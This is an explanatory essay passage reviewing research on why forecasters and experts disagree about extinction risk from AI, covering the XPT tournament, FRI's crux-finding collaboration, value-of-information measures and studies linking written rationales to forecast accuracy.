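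If the priors differ, arguments may never close the gap. People who start at 6% and 0.5% and agree exactly on the strength of every new piece of evidence will stay 2.54 apart in log odds. David Freeborn showed in earlier formal work that people can also move further apart if their background beliefs lead them to interpret the same evidence differently. McCluskey, for example, took OpenAI's efforts to suppress its models' dangerous abilities as a sign of how powerful AI was becoming, but a sceptic could take them as a sign that developers are careful.

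FRI found that participants who gave high estimates for AI risk also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks. An argument about reward tampering can't explain someone's forecast of nuclear war, so this suggests a broader disagreement about how fragile the world is, though some people may just give higher numbers. Alexander reports that FRI went back to a few forecasters in May 2023, after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and that they mostly kept their views. The sample was small, but this too looks more like the result of firm assumptions than of a lack of time to read teammates' comments.

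Both sides may also have already known the arguments. Karger watched one expert base a forecast on a book by the philosopher Toby Ord. A superforecaster answered that this was one philosopher's opinion, not evidence, and the two went back and forth without progress. On other questions, forecasters agreed to update when a teammate pointed out a key fact they had forgotten. This pattern fits the model by Srinivasan and colleagues, in which people update only on new information.

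But the arguments can't have been familiar to everyone. Alexander thought many participants had never really encountered the case for AI extinction. McCluskey's main success was with someone who found it a great mystery how an AI could understand causality. McCluskey recommended the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematical treatment of cause and effect, and the person began to think the problem might be solvable. McCluskey suspected this person had other, similar objections that never came up, so answering this one may not have changed the forecast much.

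### What coded rationales could add

No published study appears to relate coded XPT rationales to later changes in forecasts. The lack of convergence doesn't show whether rationales predicted updating, because the few people who did change their forecasts may or may not have written distinctive rationales at the start.

Coded texts could help separate the explanations for why so few people moved:

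- If both sides already knew the arguments, the superforecasters' first rationales should contain the experts' main points, and people whose first rationale lacked a point should move more when they meet it.
- If people were looking for confirmation, the reasons they added later should mostly favour their own side, and more so for 2100 than for 2024.
- If engagement was weak, later rationales should seldom mention the other side's points at all.
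- If starting assumptions differed, people should describe their opponents' arguments fairly and still give almost the same number as before.

Any such study would be difficult because forecasts changed so little. Imagine 100 forecasters, half of whom mention a certain argument, and suppose that mentioning it doubles a person's chance of making a large update. If only ten people make large updates, we would expect about seven of them to have mentioned the argument and three not to have. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a third of the time, so the researchers couldn't tell a real doubling from luck. If 50 people made large updates, the expected split would be about 33 to 17, and an imbalance at least that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

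When few forecasters change their forecasts, a rule that ignores the rationales and predicts "no change" for everyone is also very hard to beat. In the example with ten updates, it is right 90% of the time. Some of the small changes are probably noise, since a forecaster who goes from 0.5% to 0.4% may be rounding differently. A weak link between rationales and updates in the XPT would therefore not show that rationales are uninformative in general.

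### An experiment with similar and diverse rationales

Studies in which researchers controlled what forecasters read give better evidence of the effects of reading. Chen (2023), in *Exposure to Similar vs. Diverse Perspectives in Forecasting Tournaments*, analysed an experiment in which 518 members of the public gave forecasts and reasons for them. The questions covered figures such as the US poverty rate and the amount of carbon dioxide in the air one, two and twenty years ahead. Each participant then saw the forecasts and rationales of five supposed teammates and could revise their own forecasts.

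The teammates were fictional, and Chen had adapted their answers from those of subject experts. Participants saw, at random, either five similar answers or five that differed. The two sets were matched for length, but the similar answers contained at most a quarter as many distinct themes. A separate group of readers also judged the similar answers to be more alike.

Participants who saw similar answers revised 9.71% of their forecasts, compared with 6.65% among those who saw diverse ones. The difference was clear only for forecasts about the economy (11.68% against 6.46%). For climate and war, the difference was in the same direction but could easily have been due to chance. The overall test treats the 4,323 forecasts as independent, although each person supplied up to nine, so it overstates the evidence if some people revise habitually. Neither set of answers made the one-year forecasts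 significantly more accurate.

Chen suggests that people may have conformed to a united group. They may also have been reasoning sensibly, because five forecasts that agree all support a change in the same direction, while five that disagree partly cancel out. The experiment can't show how much the written reasons contributed, because everyone saw them alongside the numbers.

The result fits the XPT in that superforecasters who joined a merged team encountered conflicting views, the condition in which Chen's participants revised less. But Chen's participants took a survey designed to last no more than 90 minutes, never spoke to one another, and had graphs of past data for every question.

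Chen's data could also help test whether people's own rationales predict their updates, because participants wrote their reasons before they read anything. Chen coded only the texts that participants read. Even these data would contain few updates to study, because participants left about 92% of their forecasts unchanged.

### Changed views on Reddit

Freeborn and colleagues studied Change My View, a Reddit forum where people ask to be persuaded. A user posts an opinion, others argue against it, and the user awards a badge called a delta to a reply that changes their mind. The dataset has 3,051 original posts and about 293,000 comments. The researchers used language models to help sort the replies into ten persuasive strategies, then ran a regression to relate the strategies to the deltas.

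Conceding a point had the strongest positive association with a badge (coefficient 0.86), followed by showing empathy (0.39). Changing the subject (−0.48) and challenging the other person's assumptions (−0.37) had negative associations, and using logic and evidence had a slightly negative one (−0.16). Citing sources or expertise had no clear association. The model allows a strategy's effect to depend on how likely persuasion already seemed, so the coefficients are a better guide to direction than to size.

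These results don't show that evidence puts people off. Freeborn and colleagues warn that their label for logic and evidence may include replies that mention evidence without using it well. The strategies also weren't assigned at random, so people may concede more when the other person is already starting to change their mind, and argue harder when the other person refuses to.

The researchers coded the persuaders' writing but not the persuaded person's, so the study is evidence about the effect of reading other people's texts. In one test, they tried to predict change from the conversation as a whole by having two versions of the language model Llama 3 read part of each discussion and estimate the chance of a badge. Even after rescaling, both models' estimates were slightly less accurate than a reference forecast that ignored the text. Adding the strategy labels improved the predictions.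 Llama 3 is far weaker than current models, which might do better.

A badge is also a crude measure of updating. Users either award it or don't, so it misses small changes and changes they keep private. A superforecaster who went from 0.38% to 1% on AI extinction would have moved by almost a full unit of log odds, more than the experts' median moved during the whole tournament. On Reddit, the same person might have felt that their view hadn't changed and not awarded a badge.

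## Asking forecasters what would change their minds

Coded rationales can show which arguments forecasters mention, but not which ones their forecasts depend on. A more direct method is to ask forecasters what they would have to learn to change their forecast, and what the new forecast would be. FRI did this in April and May 2023 in an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find evidence that could settle their dispute. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project.

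FRI recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had put the probability of AI extinction below 1% in the XPT. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had recommended many of them. For eight weeks, the two groups argued on a forum and proposed cruxes. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

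The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |

As in the XPT, months of argument had little effect on the forecasts. The gap between the two groups' medians fell by a fifth in percentage points but by only 8% in log odds. The sceptics' median rose but their mean fell, so it isn't clear that they moved towards the other side.

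### The reasons people gave for updating

Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six, including the person who moved furthest (from 60% to 30%), cited how policymakers and the public reacted to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4, rather than arguments made in the project. Another of the three, who went from 21% to 18%, wrote of "thinking a bit more deeply about AI regulation". The project may have prompted that thinking.

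Of the other three, one had come to think that AI might take over without killing everyone, partly because of the forum discussions. Another had found that they had overestimated the harm early humans did to related species. The third gave no reason.

Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, one corrected a typing error and one left theirs unchanged. Some described a real change of view. A sceptic who went from 0.4% to 1.1% had begun to worry about a period in which AIs are gaining control but not yet clearly superior to humans. Other reasons had little to do with AI. One person reread the definition of a catastrophe and noticed that a collapse leading to extinction after 2100 would count. Another doubled a very low forecast because most people's were higher.

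Even a clear reason may not explain how much a forecaster changes a forecast. One sceptic, whose forecast was 0.2%, answered questions based on Carlsmith's premises and got a result about a hundred times lower. They then lowered their forecast only to 0.1%.

One sceptic, whose forecast was 0.000001%, guessed that events in the next seven years had a 50% chance of changing it, almost certainly upwards. They realised this meant the forecast must already be too low, and multiplied it by ten. They later multiplied it by ten again, with "very little in the way of logic".

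### Could each side explain the other's case?

After the project, FRI asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The two groups gave similar lists. Both wrote that the sceptics thought extinction would need many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for worry is mostly theoretical. Both also wrote that the concerned group thought alignment was difficult, progress was fast and developers had incentives to be careless. The main difference was that sceptics more often credited the concerned group with the argument that a disaster this large deserves preparation even if it is unlikely.

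This makes it hard to blame the disagreement on people never having heard the arguments, as some readers of the XPT had suggested, but it doesn't rule out subtler misunderstandings. Some participants also complained that the other group misunderstood them. Rosenberg and colleagues relied on the similarity of the lists, which is a weaker test than having outsiders guess which side wrote each summary. They call their evidence on this point "moderate" in one place and "strong" in another, and "moderate" seems right.

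### What they still disagreed about

Both groups thought that "powerful AI", which outperforms humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields, would probably exist by 2100. The sceptics' median probability was 90% and the concerned group's was 88%. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median of 2450 for the sceptics and 2045 for the concerned group. Sceptics argued that the last few tasks could take much longer than the rest, as with self-driving cars. They also argued that robots would lag behind software and that people might choose not to deploy powerful AI widely. This supports McCluskey's guess that much of the XPT disagreement was about how powerful AI would become.

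FRI also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes caused by AI: extinction, a halving of the population, or very low human wellbeing.

| When one of these outcomes happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

The 40% and 30% that Karger quoted for the next 1,000 years come from the last row. The first row shows the effect of counting more outcomes without extending the period. This raised the sceptics' median for this century from about 0.1% to 7.6%, which cut the ratio between the groups from more than 150 to less than five. However, the groups remained about 27 percentage points apart, and that gap became small only when the question also covered later centuries.

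Sceptics thought that an AI could have a huge range of goals, few of which would involve getting rid of people. Gus, a sceptic (all names are aliases), gave a 15% chance that a superintelligent AI would seek human extinction. Sceptics also argued that an AI trained on human data would pick up human values. Stella, from the concerned group, replied that a system can imitate people's behaviour without thinking as they do, and might then behave very differently in a new situation.

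**The difficulty of killing everyone.** The median sceptic gave a 1% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, ten times their forecast for an existential catastrophe. The median concerned forecaster gave 32%. As in the XPT, the possibility that people in remote places would survive can explain only part of the disagreement. Kim, a sceptic, added that the AIs most able to exterminate people would have the least need to do so.

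On the forum, Pascal asked whether sceptics would change their minds if an AI could cause extinction with less than 0.1% of its resources. Flint, who had argued that extinction would take enormous effort, said that this would sway them. Pascal then suggested that the answer depended on something measurable, how much AI had expanded the economy. Thirty years of 15% growth would make it about 66 times larger, and thirty years of 30% growth about 2,600 times larger. Pascal thought less than 0.1% of the AI's resources would be unlikely to suffice in the first case, without radical new technology, and fairly likely to suffice in the second.

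**Society's response.** James, a sceptic, compared people to an immune system that would react to early harm from AI. He also thought the researchers' high forecasts made his side's low ones more reasonable, because alarm leads to precautions. Riley, from the concerned group, pointed to the weak response to climate change and to the habit of regulating only after something has gone wrong.

The groups also disagreed about what counts as good evidence. Sceptics distrusted arguments with many steps and expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has. The concerned group thought that past rates of change were a poor guide to something as new as AI, and that humanity's survival also depended on many things going right.

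A call between Blake, a sceptic whose forecast was 0.1%, and Wesley, from the concerned group, shows how hard this difference was to resolve. Blake said that theories about the future rarely hold up in a complex world. "Why does the complexity save you?" Wesley asked, since unforeseen events could be bad as well as good. Blake conceded that current safeguards didn't look sufficient, that better ones might not arrive in time, and that this might seem inconsistent with the forecast. Wesley couldn't see how those beliefs led to a figure as low as 0.1%. The moderator suggested that Blake was leaving a lot of room for possibilities nobody had thought of, and Blake said that this might be fair. If so, Blake's forecast rested mostly on a general expectation that things turn out all right, which no particular fact about AI could easily change.

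### Measuring how much a crux matters

Participants and FRI came up with about 250 possible cruxes and turned the best into forecasting questions, nearly all resolving by 2030. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely catastrophe would be if the event happened. FRI then calculated what their forecast of catastrophe would be if the event didn't happen.

The value of information measures how much a person expects to learn from the answer. Call the crux C and the catastrophe U. The formula is

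VOI = P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U|not C), P(U))

where D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)). D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far a new probability q is from an old one p. With base-10 logarithms, as FRI used, it is also the improvement in log score that the person expects from switching from p to q, if q is right.

FRI gives two examples of cruxes about as informative as a typical participant's best one:

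| | Concerned | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast now | 25% | 1% |
| Probability of the crux | 20% | 20% |
| Forecast if it happens | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| Forecast if it doesn't | 29.7% | 0.41% |
| Value of information | 0.0127 | 0.0023 |
| Share of the maximum | 5% | 9.5% |

For the concerned forecaster, D is 0.0536 if the crux happens and 0.0025 if it doesn't, so the value is 0.2 × 0.0536 + 0.8 × 0.0025 = 0.0127. The maximum is what the person would expect to learn from an oracle that revealed whether AI will cause a catastrophe. That is 0.244 for someone at 25% and 0.024 for someone at 1%, who is already fairly sure of the answer. The sceptic's crux therefore has a lower value but removes a larger share of the sceptic's uncertainty than the concerned forecaster's crux removes of theirs.

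The two possible forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, must average to the present one. Here, 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%. This limits how much sceptics can expect to change their minds. Someone whose forecast is 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1% or above, however open-minded they are.

### Why the best shared crux closes so little of the gap

The value of discrimination measures how much closer two people should expect their forecasts to be once a crux resolves. For forecasts a and b, FRI defines disagreement as D(a, b) + D(b, a). The value of discrimination is the pair's current disagreement minus their average disagreement after the crux resolves. The average weights each result by its probability, which FRI calculates from the geometric mean of the pair's odds on the crux. A negative value means that they should expect to move further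 apart.

In an invented example from the study's appendix, Alice is 99% sure that AGI will arrive and Bob is 99% sure that it won't. They agree that AGI would bring a 60% chance of doom, so their current forecasts of doom are 60% and 1%. If AGI arrives, Bob's forecast rises to 60%, the same as Alice's. If it doesn't, Alice stays at 60% and Bob falls to 0.4%. On average, their disagreement shrinks by about 40%.

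The real cruxes did far worse. The best one asked whether METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Counting two versions of this question, it was the most convergent crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. For the median pair, Blake and Yael, the numbers were:

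| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Probability of the crux | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Forecast if it happens | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Forecast if it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

If METR finds these abilities, Yael becomes more worried and Blake barely reacts, so the gap between them grows. They converge only if METR doesn't find the abilities, which somewhat reassures Yael. The combined probability of the crux is 22%, and the expected disagreement falls by 5.35%. Rosenberg and colleagues convert this to 1.2 percentage points, though averaging the gaps in the table gives about 1.0.

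The effect is so small because each person's forecast is already an average of the two they might hold later, weighted by their probability for the crux. If Blake and Yael gave the crux the same probability, their present gap could be no larger than the average of the two later gaps, so they couldn't expect to converge. They can expect to converge only because they give it different probabilities, and those probabilities, 15% and 31.5%, aren't very far apart. A shared crux works well when two people expect different things by 2030 but would draw similar conclusions from what happens, and sceptics and concerned participants often drew different conclusions.

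Some cruxes should even widen disagreement. The worst was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say by 2030 that their estimate of the risk had halved. Riley, who put the risk at 30%, would lower that to 15% if they did and raise it to 33.8% if they didn't. Claire, a sceptic who put it at 0.0000001%, wouldn't change that estimate either way. Both thought this probably wouldn't happen, so they expected their disagreement to grow by about 10%.

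### What a crux adds to a rationale

In an ordinary rationale, a forecaster may write a paragraph about economic growth without saying whether the forecast depends on it. In this project, the median member of each group said that average US growth of 4% a year or more up to 2030 would not change their forecast at all. The same was true of a law requiring AI systems to be tested before deployment. People often discuss both in debates about AI, so counting mentions would exaggerate their effect on forecasts.

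A crux also shows the direction of an argument, which a topic label can hide. FRI asked whether world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070. Vincent and Stella, both from the concerned group, thought this quite likely and relevant. If it happened, Vincent would put the risk at 60%, because economically useful AI and dangerous AI have a lot in common. Stella would put it at 1%. The question excluded production by AI outside human control, so she thought such growth would show that people could control very capable systems. Someone labelling rationales by topic could easily give these two the same label. Across both groups, ten people would become more worried, eight less worried and four neither.

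An imprecise or badly chosen crux can make an important argument look irrelevant. Both sides named instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would all seek things like resources and self-preservation, as one of the best arguments for worry. Yet the median person in each group said four peer-reviewed examples of it wouldn't change their forecast. One participant thought such examples were easy to produce, and another couldn't tell what would count.

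A forecaster can also name a crux that shows whom they trust but not what evidence would persuade them. For both groups, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether people on their own side would change their minds. Sceptics would learn most from superforecasters becoming more worried, and concerned participants from alignment researchers becoming less worried. They probably expected that people they trusted would change their minds only if something important had happened, and weren't planning simply to copy them.

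Even good cruxes leave most of each forecast unexplained. The median concerned participant's single most informative question would remove only about 5% of their uncertainty, and the median sceptic's about 10%. Several cruxes together might remove more, but FRI didn't ask how participants would respond to combinations.

### Getting better questions from interviews

Perhaps FRI hadn't found the right cruxes. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested another way to find them. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, asking each for plausible events that would greatly change their estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100. They called the method "conditional trees" because one event can branch from another. For example, an expert might say that a disaster would change their estimate only if governments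 then failed to respond.

The interviews led to 75 forecasting questions. For each question, eight superforecasters estimated how likely the event was and how it would change their forecast of extinction. The researchers then compared 13 of these questions with the ten AI questions with the most forecasters on two popular platforms.

Nine of the 13 questions from the interviews were more informative than every platform question. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms (p = 0.025). The most informative question overall, about AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffectual response, had an average value of 6.3% of the maximum. The most informative platform question, about success in aligning superhuman AI, had an average value of 0.28%.

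The comparison is a little unfair to the platforms, whose users choose questions because they find them interesting, not because the answers would help much in forecasting extinction. Eight forecasters is also a very small sample, and they made many of their estimates quickly. Still, the result is a reason for caution when using platform comments to learn what AI risk estimates are based on. The busiest questions may attract the most reasons but have little to do with anyone's forecast of extinction.

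The study also found weak signs of the division seen in the adversarial collaboration. The superforecasters learned most from questions about concrete harm, while experts also cared about alignment and advanced capabilities. But 6.3% is still a small share, so better questions don't seem to remove the basic difficulty of learning about 2100 from events in the next few years.

### Do people update as they said they would?

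A stated crux is a forecast of the forecaster's own future opinion, and it may be wrong. Participants' answers could change a lot when they spent longer on them. FRI asked what they would think if AI caused a disaster by 2030, followed within three years by a larger one. After about ten minutes' thought, the concerned group's median forecast of catastrophe in that case was 37%, well above its usual forecast. When FRI asked again and suggested spending about an hour, the median was 17%, below its usual forecast. Individual answers on the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%.

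FRI dropped only 13 of 647 sets of forecasts for being incoherent or implying certainty, but a coherent answer can still be a poor prediction of what the forecaster will do.

Concerned participants in the project mostly expected new AI policies to affect their forecasts only slightly. On one question, their median forecast was 20% if the United States adopted at least four of twelve proposed policies and about 23% if it didn't. Yet three of them lowered their forecasts within weeks because policymakers and the public were paying more attention, or because regulation now seemed more likely. Rosenberg and colleagues consider this inconsistent, but it might not be, since a sudden change in public opinion could be a better indicator of society's response than four particular rules. Still, it suggests that people aren't good at listing in advance the events that will change their minds.

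The cruxes can provide a better test once they resolve. One was whether, by 2030, AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved Hilbert problem or an unsolved Millennium Prize problem. In 2023, the median concerned participant gave this a 10% chance and the median sceptic 20%. If it happened, the sceptics' median forecast of catastrophe would be 0.12% rather than 0.10%, and the concerned group's would be 20% rather than about 24%.

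The concerned group's prediction is doubtful, because another table in the study shows that seven of eight concerned participants would become more worried if AI solved such a problem. After a crux resolves, FRI could ask the participants for new forecasts and compare each with what that person said in 2023. It would also have to ask what else had changed their minds, because much has happened in AI since then. McCaslin and colleagues propose a similar check for their own questions, starting in 2030.

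## Testing whether better rationales go with better forecasts

A better explanation is a reason to trust one forecast of human extinction from AI over another only if better explanations go with more accurate forecasts. Nobody can check this for extinction, but researchers can check it for short-run political questions whose outcomes are known.

### Accuracy on 368 political questions

The June 2026 study by Karvetski and colleagues used rationales from the geopolitical tournament that produced the first superforecasters, which a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Participants left 424,764 rationales, but many were only stock phrases picked from a menu. "Affirming prior forecast" alone appears more than 37,000 times. The researchers therefore kept only each person's first rationale on a yes-or-no question, and only if it had at least ten words. This left 55,463 rationales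 on 368 questions, with a median length of 35 words.

They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst scores 1. In December 2013, for example, one forecaster gave a 2% chance that six-country talks with North Korea would resume before the new year, partly because so little time was left. The talks didn't resume, so the score was (0.02 − 0)² = 0.0004. If they had resumed, it would have been (0.02 − 1)² = 0.96.

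A good score may just mean that the question was easy, so the researchers compared each forecast with the median of the 11 forecasts before it. If that median had been 10% for the North Korean talks, the median's Brier score would have been 0.01, and the forecaster would have beaten it by 0.0096. In the whole dataset, 43% of forecasts did better than the median of the previous 11 and 48% did worse. They also calculated each forecaster's average accuracy over a season, relative to other people on the same questions.

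### Sixty patterns of reasoning

Karvetski's team described 60 patterns that might appear in a rationale and guessed in advance how each would relate to accuracy. For instance, "statistical reasoning" means drawing on past events or data, and "simplification bias" means oversimplifying a situation. The language model GPT-4o scored every rationale 0, 1 or 2 on each pattern. The researchers then used a regression to combine the scores into a composite, which they always tested on data they hadn't used to fit the regression.

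The composite correlated at 0.19 with the accuracy of individual forecasts and at 0.51 with the accuracy of forecasters. If the scores were normally distributed, the better-scoring of two random rationales would come with the more accurate forecast about 56% of the time, and the better-scoring of two forecasters would be the more accurate one about 67% of the time. The second figure is higher because luck averages out over many questions. On a single question, a forecaster who correctly gives an event a 10% chance will still score badly if it happens.

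The best sign of accuracy was a match between the text and the number, so that forecasters who sounded unsure also gave probabilities that reflected their doubt. More accurate forecasters also tended to mention how much time was left and to agree with points their teammates had made. Worse forecasts went with extreme confidence, one-sided use of evidence, simplification and the "inside view", which means judging a case without considering precedents. The researchers had correctly guessed the direction of 34 of the 36 patterns that were clearly related to accuracy. One exception was complaining that a situation was too complex to forecast, which better forecasters did slightly more often.

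GPT-4o's training data ran to October 2023 and might have included the outcomes of some of these events. The researchers therefore applied the same composite, without refitting it, to a later FRI experiment whose questions resolved in summer 2025. The correlations were 0.16 per forecast and 0.46 per forecaster, so training on the outcomes can't explain most of the original result.

Using Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of GPT-4o also gave similar correlations (0.15 and 0.54), although the two models' labels agreed only moderately (kappa 0.59). Small changes to the instructions, such as listing the patterns in a different order, left 82% to 95% of GPT-4o's labels the same. When GPT-4o was asked about each pattern separately, in a sample of 500 rationales, only about 60% of the labels stayed the same. It also marked 497 of the rationales as clearly mismatched with their forecasts, far more than when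 it scored all 60 patterns together. Anyone who applies the method to new texts should therefore read some of the labels before trusting the totals.

### Better at finding weak forecasts

The composite score is better at identifying poor forecasts than good ones. The researchers sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups by score. On average, the lowest group did worse than the local crowd by 0.13 Brier points and the third-lowest by only 0.04. Accuracy improved by just 0.01 points across the middle three groups and 0.02 across the top three. Part of the reason may be that nearly all rationales matched their forecasts, so the most useful pattern mainly identifies the few that didn't.

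For forecasters, accuracy kept rising at higher scores, but the largest gain was again at the low end of the scale. A reader could use the composite to discard careless rationales, but it would be little help in choosing between two competent ones, which is what readers of the XPT usually have to do.

The researchers also tried to improve a group forecast by taking the first 30 forecasts on a question and keeping only the ten or twenty with the highest-scoring rationales. This did little to improve the median, which most outliers barely affect anyway. Selecting people by their past accuracy, or by the quality of their rationales over a whole season, worked better. Weighting the XPT's extinction forecasts by the quality of their rationales would therefore probably change the medians little.

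None of this shows that writing in a certain way makes people more accurate. The tournament randomly assigned some participants to about an hour of training in probability, and among newcomers, the trained group wrote longer rationales with more statistical reasoning. Their forecasts weren't significantly more accurate, though this comparison involved only 413 people. In the tournament as a whole, training did improve accuracy by about 8% to 10%, according to *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020), but it may have improved the forecasts and the rationales separately.

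Earlier researchers had to rely on word lists and simpler software. Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020), in *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, compared the best and worst forecasters on a public website and could use their writing to tell them apart about 70% of the time. The best wrote more, expressed more uncertainty and referred more to the past. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, looked for comparison classes, or groups of similar past cases, in rationales. When asked whether North Korea would launch a missile, for example, one person wrote about Kim Jong Un's need for attention, while another used a comparison class by noting when the last such launch had been. Forecasters' accuracy correlated with using comparison classes (0.32) and with weighing conflicting considerations (0.28).

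### Human readers and length

In the tournament's last season, forecasters used a checklist from their training to rate the usefulness of other people's rationales from 1 to 5. Karvetski and colleagues compared these ratings with the composite. They made the same comparison for the 2025 experiment, where participants had rated how helpful each rationale was.

| Correlation with accuracy | Composite | Human ratings |
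|---|---|---|
| 2011–2015 tournament, per forecast | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| 2011–2015 tournament, per forecaster | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 2025 experiment, per forecast | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| 2025 experiment, per forecaster | 0.46 | 0.33 |

The comparison in the first row isn't quite fair to the human raters, who saw only the text. GPT-4o also saw the probability, because it had to judge whether the text matched it. In the 2025 experiment, people did slightly better than the composite on individual forecasts.

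Still, the older ratings seem to be based on the wrong things. They had a correlation of 0.62 with length, measured as the square root of the word count. In the full dataset, length had almost no correlation with the accuracy of individual forecasts (below 0.01), so a longer text doesn't make a particular forecast more credible. Its correlation with the accuracy of forecasters was 0.24, so people who habitually write more are somewhat better forecasters. The raters also hardly penalised extreme confidence, which was the strongest warning sign in the researchers' analysis of the same texts, and they didn't agree much with one another (average kappa 0.24).

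In the 2025 experiment, length again correlated more strongly with people's ratings (0.53) than any of the 60 patterns did. This is a reason to be wary of the XPT's prizes for persuasive rationales, because its participants may also have favoured texts that looked thorough.

### Small and frequent updates

How people revise their forecasts predicts their accuracy about as well as how they explain them. Karvetski's team tested several ways to predict a forecaster's accuracy in one season of the older tournament. Accuracy in the previous season was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.70. The average size of a forecaster's updates came next at 0.57, followed by the rationale composite at 0.55.

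Atanasov and colleagues had studied updates in the same tournament in more detail. Their main sample of 515 people averaged two forecasts per question and changed their forecast by 20 percentage points when they updated. Superforecasters made about five forecasts per question and changed them by 11 points. People who made small updates were more accurate from the start, so they had less to correct. Frequent updaters started no better than others but improved as the question went on.

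The XPT superforecasters' tiny updates on AI extinction are not a sign of the same skill, since nearly any change to a forecast below 1% is small in percentage points. The tournament's questions were also open for a median of 81 days, and news kept arriving while they were open. A forecaster who hardly changes a forecast about 2100 may be well calibrated or may not have learned anything relevant.

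### Why this may not carry over to extinction

Some of the patterns associated with accuracy in the older tournament would mean something different in a rationale about AI extinction. Taking the inside view counted against forecasters in that tournament, but extinction by AI has no past rate, so nearly everyone who writes about it has to take an inside view to some extent. Words like "could" and "might" also lowered the composite, but they are hard to avoid when discussing machines that nobody has built. Abstract reasoning counted slightly against forecasters too. People who worry about AI would probably score lower on the composite because of their subject, even when they reason well.

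Other patterns may favour sceptics for equally poor reasons. Mentioning the time left is sensible when a government has eleven days to arrange talks, because things usually stay the same over such a short period, but it is less useful over 78 years. Calling an outcome inevitable or impossible also raised the composite, perhaps because many events are almost impossible within a few weeks.

The XPT's texts also differ greatly from a 35-word note. A team page gives reasons for both higher and lower forecasts, so it has no single level of confidence to compare with a probability. This makes the best of the 60 patterns nearly useless there. Individual XPT rationales would suit the method better.

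The largest problem is that nobody can fit or test a composite without outcomes. Even if some extinction questions resolved, it would take many of them to tell good forecasts from bad ones at such low probabilities. Suppose one person gave each of 100 independent risks a 3% chance, and another gave each 0.38%. If none of the events happened, that would be decent evidence for the second person's forecasts, since the chance of that result is about 68% under them and about 5% under the first person's. But that comparison uses 100 separate risks, and there is only one question about AI extinction by 2100.

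### The first XPT questions to resolve

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) summarises the results for 38 shorter-run XPT questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Forecasters expected slower progress than occurred on all four questions about AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
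|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each result between two and four times the superforecasters' probability. The four results aren't independent, since they all reflect the unexpectedly fast improvement of AI systems, so we can't multiply these ratios to get odds of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. Together, the results probably favour the experts by little more than one of the ratios alone.

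It also fits the results of the AI benchmark contests that the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, described in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Superforecasters on the website Hypermind underestimated progress by the widest margins. By the second year, machine learning researchers were better calibrated, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low. So the XPT's superforecasters were probably not just unlucky.

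However, experts were too optimistic about climate technology. Their median forecast was that direct air capture would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the atmosphere in 2024. Superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also greatly underestimated the cost of green hydrogen, experts more so than superforecasters. Experts predicted faster progress than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, and their forecasts happened to be more accurate for AI.

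Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were about equally accurate, and both groups easily beat educated members of the public. But the typical participant did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which suits such rules. The group median was considerably better than the typical individual, but it didn't clearly beat the trend rule.

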